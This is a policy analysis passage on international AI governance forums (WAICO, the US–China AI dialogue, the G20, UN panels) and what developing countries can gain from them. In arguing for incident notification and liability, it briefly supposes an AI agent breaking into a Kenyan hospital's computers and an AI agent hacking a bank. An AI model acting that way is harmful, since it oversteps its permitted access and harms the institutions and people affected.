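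On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. Arab48 adds Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian states.

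WAICO has far more African members than the International Network, whose only African member is Kenya. According to Xinhua, WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". That could include testing models, but there is no public sign that WAICO has tested one or that its founding agreement has taken effect.

Members would gain most if China offered them something they can't already get, such as access to new Chinese models before release or a share in writing the tests. Without either, WAICO may mainly help Chinese companies find customers. Brazil and Indonesia could use their membership to ask for pre-release access while China still wants to show that the organisation is useful. They would also have to consider that American developers might become more cautious about sharing unreleased models with institutes in WAICO countries.

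### Talks between the developers' home governments

The United States and China have much more influence over model releases than any of these forums, because nearly all frontier developers are based there. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

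US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable.

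If the two governments did agree on tests, developing countries could benefit from safer models without having had any say in the tests. Incidents are more worrying. The new channel would connect Washington with Beijing, and nothing made public so far obliges either of them to warn Kenya if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Kenyan hospital's computers. Developing countries could use the UN to ask for a rule requiring any government that learns of such an attack to tell the country affected.

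KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also said at the same press conference that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. He has not explained how he would stop them, but if he succeeded, countries such as India would have less chance of gaining influence by hosting frontier training.

Some developing countries also take part in rich countries' meetings. France brought India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt into its G7 discussions in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. But guests return only if the next host invites them. The G20 is more promising because Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa are full members alongside the United States and China. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency to seek a single set of AI principles and standards. But even full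 membership is not secure. In November 2025, Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20 summit in Florida.

### Do these governments want the same things?

The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. The countries did not agree on what to do about it. Jahangir and Hendrix collected statements that week from the General Assembly and the Security Council.

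| Country | Position | What it could mean for a shared institute |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Refused to surrender its "technological future to paranoia" | More interest in whether AI works in clinics and farms than in catastrophic risks |
| Argentina | Opposed regulating in advance and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents | Possible support for voluntary tests, but not for power to delay a release |
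| Pakistan | Took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned against "a new form of gatekeeping" | Support for oversight that does not restrict access to chips or models |
| India | Defended each nation's right to develop its own models | More interest in national institutes than in a body above them |

Barbados and Argentina disagree about liability. Mottley wants an AI laboratory to pay if its agent hacks a bank, whereas Argentina's President Javier Milei wants to limit what such companies might owe. No forum can represent both positions as a single Global South view.

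*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) sorts countries by their capabilities and what they want from AI governance. Most African Union members put development first. Southeast Asian countries try to balance rules with growth. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want control over their own technology and rules, while small island states in the Caribbean and Pacific rely on larger organisations for both. Cai and Guan conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become a "third pole" soon, but that its countries could cooperate on particular issues such as cheaper computing power, open models and data in local languages.

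They work at Fudan University in Shanghai and wrote the paper for the city's World AI Conference, which opened the day after China launched WAICO there. They describe China's own governance plan favourably, and their view that practical capability matters more than "seats at the table" suits China, which sells computing equipment. But their doubts about a united Global South don't obviously serve China, which would like to lead one, and the speeches in New York support those doubts.

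Their categories are less reliable for predicting what a particular government will do. Nigeria and South Africa are both African Union members with large development needs, but one warned against paranoia and the other asked for mandatory incident reports. Barbados is supposed to depend on rules made by others, but it hosted a summit to propose new ones.

### Is a seat any use without testers?

The forums differ most in what they could offer beyond information.

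| Forum | Being informed | Supplying evidence | Writing standards | Delaying or attaching conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | Yes, through a yearly report | Yes, if researchers publish it | Possible, if work on the Bridgetown framework begins | No |
| BRICS | Partly, on cyber threats to finance | Only if members take up Ramaphosa's idea | Joint statements so far | No |
| WAICO | Nothing public yet | Nothing public yet | Its broad purpose would allow it | No |
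| US–China dialogue | Only if the two governments choose to share | No | No | Only for the United States and China |

A government without technical staff can still use a seat at the UN if it borrows experts. Small island states did this in climate negotiations. Their alliance, to which Barbados belongs, campaigned for a limit of 1.5°C on global warming when most governments had settled on 2°C. Climate Analytics, an institute based in Berlin, gave the alliance scientific support. From 2013 to 2015, a formal UN process put scientists' evidence directly to negotiators, and its final report rejected the idea that 2°C was a safe limit. The Paris Agreement then included the aim of trying to stay within 1.5°C.

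The islands needed votes, scientists on loan and a formal channel between the two. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want the same for AI. But borrowed experts would be less useful in AI negotiations unless they also had access to the models, because much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies, whereas climate scientists could publish their data.

Nobody has to respond to the findings of an institute without a seat. MiJaBench, a paper by Brazilian researchers, found flaws in how models refuse hateful requests, for example, but no developer had to explain them. The UN panel gives such work a better chance of being noticed. Its report used published research on dangerous medical translations in Tigrinya, and one of its later papers stresses the value of testing in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said models perform much worse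 in African languages and Caribbean creoles. However, there is no public sign that a developer has changed a model because of these UN texts.

The clearest case of a company changing its plans comes from a regulator. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, after finding that Meta's new privacy policy told users too little and that Meta made it too hard for them to object. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, once Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out children's data. Brazil set these conditions without testing any model or consulting an international forum. The order covered only data from Brazil, and it worked because the authority could fine Meta and Meta wanted to keep training on that data.

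The same approach would be stronger if several countries used it together. Before the Dialogue meets in May 2027, Kenya, Brazil and India could each run the same safety test in their own languages and publish the results. Their delegates could then propose that every developer report its test results for each language. Even if the United States blocked the proposal in New York, their regulators could require such reports at home.
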